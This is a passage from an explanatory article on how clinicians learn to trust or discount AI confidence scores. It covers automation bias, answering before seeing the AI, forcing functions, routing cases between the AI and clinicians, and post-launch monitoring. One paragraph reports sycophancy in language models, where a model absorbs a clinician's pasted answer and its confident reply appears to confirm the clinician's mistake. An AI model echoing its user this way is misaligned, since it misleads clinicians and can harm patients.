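2. Her prediction error is 0 − 0.87 = −0.87.
3. After wrong answers, people in this group had average learning rates of 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*. Her *b* falls to 0.62 − 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.22, and her *w* falls to 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.20 = 0.50.
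4. The next time she sees 90%, she gives the AI a 79% chance. For a score of 50%, her estimate falls from 65% to 55%.

One confident error therefore makes a user more sceptical of every score. By the end, people in this group had a *b* of about −1.9 and a *w* of about 2.8, so they treated a score of 60% as 32% and a score of 90% as 99%.

The experiment shows that people can adjust to a biased score, but it made the adjustment unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99 as calculated from the published distributions, compared with 0.65 to 0.85 in the tests on medical questions described earlier. Participants could do very well by finding a single cut-off, about 75% for the overconfident AI, without learning what any particular score meant.

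Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants also couldn't form a useful opinion of their own. The experiment therefore can't show whether people learn when to keep their own answer. In clinics, people rarely learn the right answer within seconds, if at all.

### When physicians don't learn

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found much less learning among 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

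The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. At the end, physicians rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each group.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Right answer for both |
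|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them after 60 patients. Their attitudes to AI, measured in the first experiment, made no significant difference.

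Both studies gave instant feedback, but on different things:

| | *Learning to Trust* | *Doctors vs. Algorithms* |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each case | Whether the AI was right | Whether the patient recovered |
| What people had to work out | Which scores went with right answers | Recovery rates with and without the drug, for each label |
| Effect of people's choices on the evidence | None | They decided which patients went untreated |
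| What the AI provided | A score that varied | One of two labels, with no score |

A physician can't tell from a single recovery that a label is wrong. They have to compare treated and untreated patients in both groups, and the physicians' own choices made that difficult. In the first experiment, they left only about 3 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug. They treated fewer "low sensitivity" patients, so fewer of those recovered, about 14 compared with 19, which made the false label seem true.

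That can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. But the physicians would have seen about 16 treated "high sensitivity" patients recover and only 8 treated "low sensitivity" ones. Their ratings of about 70 for the "high sensitivity" group also match the share of treated patients who recovered, as if they had paid little attention to recoveries without the drug.

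Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been reasonable to trust the labels, since they knew nothing about the disease and many would have assumed that someone had validated the AI. That is a fair defence of the physicians' first few decisions, but not of rating a useless drug at 68 after seeing the evidence.

In clinical work, radiologists usually learn how the patient fared but not whether the AI was right. If a patient recovers on antibiotics, the radiologist still doesn't know whether the AI was right about the pneumonia. Training should therefore use past films with confirmed diagnoses. The radiologist reads a film, sees the AI's confidence score and learns whether the AI was right. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took 154 seconds per patient, and at that rate 50 films would take a little over two hours. The AI should be wrong as often on these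 films as it is in normal use, or the radiologist will learn to trust it too much or too little.

### Answering before seeing the AI

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, automatic judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" do this. With an AI, the simplest version is to make users record their own answer before they see the AI's.

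*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two orders of work among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's scores immediately, and eight saw them only after answering.

Those who answered first were less influenced by the AI. They reported 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. But they also hardly used it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. Accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others. Overall accuracy is a weak test here because only 7% of the findings were present, so marking everything absent would have scored 93%. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, those who answered first did slightly worse than the others when the AI was right (94% vs. 96%) and slightly better when it was wrong (66%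 vs. 62%).

Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not measurably add time, though a study this small could have missed a difference. The radiologists who answered first still disliked doing so. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were less inclined to agree that the AI saved them time.

Physicians were happier with a system that discussed their answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), 70 physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group could use it from the start, while the other answered first and then saw the model's answer and a summary of where it agreed with and differed from their own.

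Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds instead of 631), which could also be due to chance. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. Participants in the veterinary study may therefore have disliked what happened after their first answer more than having to give one.

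Having clinicians answer first can cause another problem with language models. Physicians in the second group pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and Everett and colleagues saw signs that this influenced its supposedly independent analysis. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a loop in which a clinician's mistake steers the model and the model's confident reply then seems to confirm it. The paper suggests recording both judgements before either is shared, but did not test this. Software could do this by getting the model's answer before sending the model the clinician's.

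### Delays and other prompts to think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing functions with an ordinary display. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Participants with the ordinary display saw its advice at once. The others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

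| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right (implied by the two rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing functions more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people without the AI still did much better. Overall accuracy didn't improve, so people must have rejected more of the good advice too. A hospital would benefit only if following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring right advice. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly.

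Some participants who saw advice immediately also saw a confidence score, but only when the AI was unsure. They did no better than those who saw no score. This is some evidence against showing only low scores, though the AI was simulated and there was only one kind of mistake.

The waiting version adds 30 seconds per case, or 25 minutes for a radiologist who reads 50 films. Participants rated systems with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated these systems lower for trust and liking, but those differences could be due to chance.

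Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. The rate of fully correct replacements when the AI was wrong supports this, rising from 2% to 11% among those people and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

The benefit may not extend to professional judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The failure was clearest among the people who least enjoy thinking hard.

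### Calibrating users' confidence in themselves

A user can compare the AI's score with her own chance of being right only if she knows both. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried three exercises to help people judge their own accuracy. In the first test, 241 people guessed incomes without an AI. Some listed reasons their answer might be wrong, some bet up to ten coins on it, and some first completed 20 extra cases with feedback on their accuracy and confidence.

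Listing reasons and getting feedback both made people's confidence match their accuracy better, but betting did not significantly improve the match. People who listed reasons found the task more demanding and complex. The feedback session took extra time but didn't make the experience worse. Participants who did no exercise were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own calibration higher than people who had listed reasons or received feedback did.

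The researchers then gave the feedback session to about half of 117 new participants, and all of them worked with an AI that showed its scores. The trained group rejected good advice less often than the untrained group and was more accurate at the end. It didn't follow bad advice significantly less often, and it was no more accurate when it disagreed with the AI.

Much of the gain probably came from learning the task. After 20 cases with answers, trained participants were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, which was right 75% of the time. Seeing the advice brought no significant improvement. Trained participants also chose the more confident answer, their own or the AI's, more often than the untrained group did, so they made more errors when the AI's score was high on a wrong answer or low on a right one. A hospital should therefore check the AI's scores before it trains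 staff to compare them with their own confidence.

### Checking against similar cases

A display can give users something to check the advice against, instead of making them think for longer. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays that other physicians had given the same diagnosis. A mismatch between these and the patient's X-ray was meant to expose a mistake by the AI.

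| What physicians saw | Correct when AI right | Correct when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and highlighted region | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and similar cases | 69% | 27% |

The paper reports an "overall accuracy" of 70% for physicians shown similar cases, but that figure covers only films the AI got right. Across all films, a third of which the AI got wrong, accuracy was about 55% with similar cases and 52% with the diagnosis alone. Each physician read three films per display, so this difference could easily be chance.

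Similar cases were mainly meant to help physicians when the AI was wrong, but they didn't help at all then. One reason may be that they illustrated only the AI's diagnosis. A physician who suspects an old scar when the AI suggests pneumonia needs to see examples of both. To show her both, the system would need her to give her own diagnosis first.

The study does not report how much time the display added or how much physicians liked it. In the skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues, people spent over three times as long on similar images as on a list of probabilities.

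### Sending each case to the AI, the human or both

If people combine a score badly with their own judgement, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did, the hospital can instead use the AI's score to decide who handles each case. The following illustrative figures for 100 films show how a hospital could set up such a routing system.

| AI's score | Films | AI alone right | Radiologist alone right | Radiologist with AI right | Best route |
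|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 96% | 84% | 92% | AI alone |
| Medium | 30 | 75% | 70% | 80% | Both |
| Low | 20 | 50% | 70% | 60% | Radiologist alone |

Routing gets 48 + 24 + 14 = 86 films right. Showing the radiologist the AI's output on every film gets 82 right and requires her to read twice as many films. But with routing, nobody would look for the two errors among the 50 films that the AI handles alone. If those errors could be dangerous, the hospital may prefer to have someone read these films too.

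CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an AI's confidence score to decide whether to accept its diagnosis or refer the case to a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the AI was better at recognising early scarring. The system cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74–92%.

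The routing rule can greatly affect how many patients go to experts. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two systems for detecting fluid around the lungs. One took account of the model's uncertainty and sent 36% of patients to experts, while the other sent 69%. Both scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that penalises missed cases and false alarms.

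Most tests of such systems combine past human and AI answers on a computer. They assume that a clinician who receives a case from the AI will handle it as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, checked that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients with breathing failure, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. They saw the first three patients without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold.

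| | Decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it was not. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. If so, sending the whole case to the clinician without any AI output would be safer than withholding only some of the predictions.

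Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers didn't test whether the gap between the two increases was statistically significant. The system also used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions, which a program in clinical use can't do.

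The Swedish MASAI trial provides the best evidence for routing in practice. The AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram, and screening found more cancers than standard double reading did. Radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so routing may not account for the whole increase.

### Monitoring after launch

Results from the first weeks may not last. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They distinguish two such changes. The habituation effect is the difference between what experienced users gain from the AI and what first-time users gain. If newcomers gain 6 percentage points from the AI this month and staff who have used it for a year gain 2, the effect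 is −4. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost access to the AI and people who never had it, when both work without it.

To measure both, they propose giving some staff the AI throughout and others not at all, while the rest start or stop at different times. A hospital that introduces a program one department at a time can estimate the habituation effect at little extra cost. The rest of the monitoring can be a fixed routine:

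1. **Log every decision.** Record the recommendation, the score, the software version, the site, the time taken and the final answer. If staff normally see the AI at once, ask for a first answer on a random sample, such as one case in 20, so that the hospital can calculate RAIR and RSR.
2. **Hide the AI on a small random sample.** The software still records what it would have shown, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. Comparing these cases with staff's accuracy before the launch can reveal a loss of skill. Do this only where reading without AI is still acceptable care.
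3. **Audit overrides and accepted advice.** A review of overrides alone can't find automation bias, because those are the cases in which staff resisted the AI. Confirm the diagnosis in the same way for both. If only patients with a flagged film get a CT scan, the program's misses will stay hidden. Ma and colleagues also advise comparing people's confidence with the AI's in each error, to see which of the two was misleading.
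4. **Recheck calibration and AUROC at each site.** Do this every quarter and after every software update.
5. **Set the level for withdrawing the score before the launch.** Suppose a site confirms 200 recommendations marked 95% each quarter. About 10 should be wrong. If the score is still accurate, 18 or more errors will occur by chance only about once in 80 quarters, so 18 is a sensible level at which to hide the score and investigate. This rule would almost always catch a fall in accuracy to 85% within one quarter, and would catch a fall to 90% about 70% of the time.

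The hospital's next step depends on the fault. As before the launch, it can recalibrate a score that still ranks recommendations well and should hide one that no longer does. If the AUROC has fallen clearly below 0.5, wrong recommendations now tend to get higher scores than correct ones, and many users won't work that out. If the AI has become less accurate than staff working alone, the hospital should consider withdrawing the recommendations as well as the score. It should also tell staff when it changes a score, because people who have learned to discount an inflated 90% may keep doing so after the correction.
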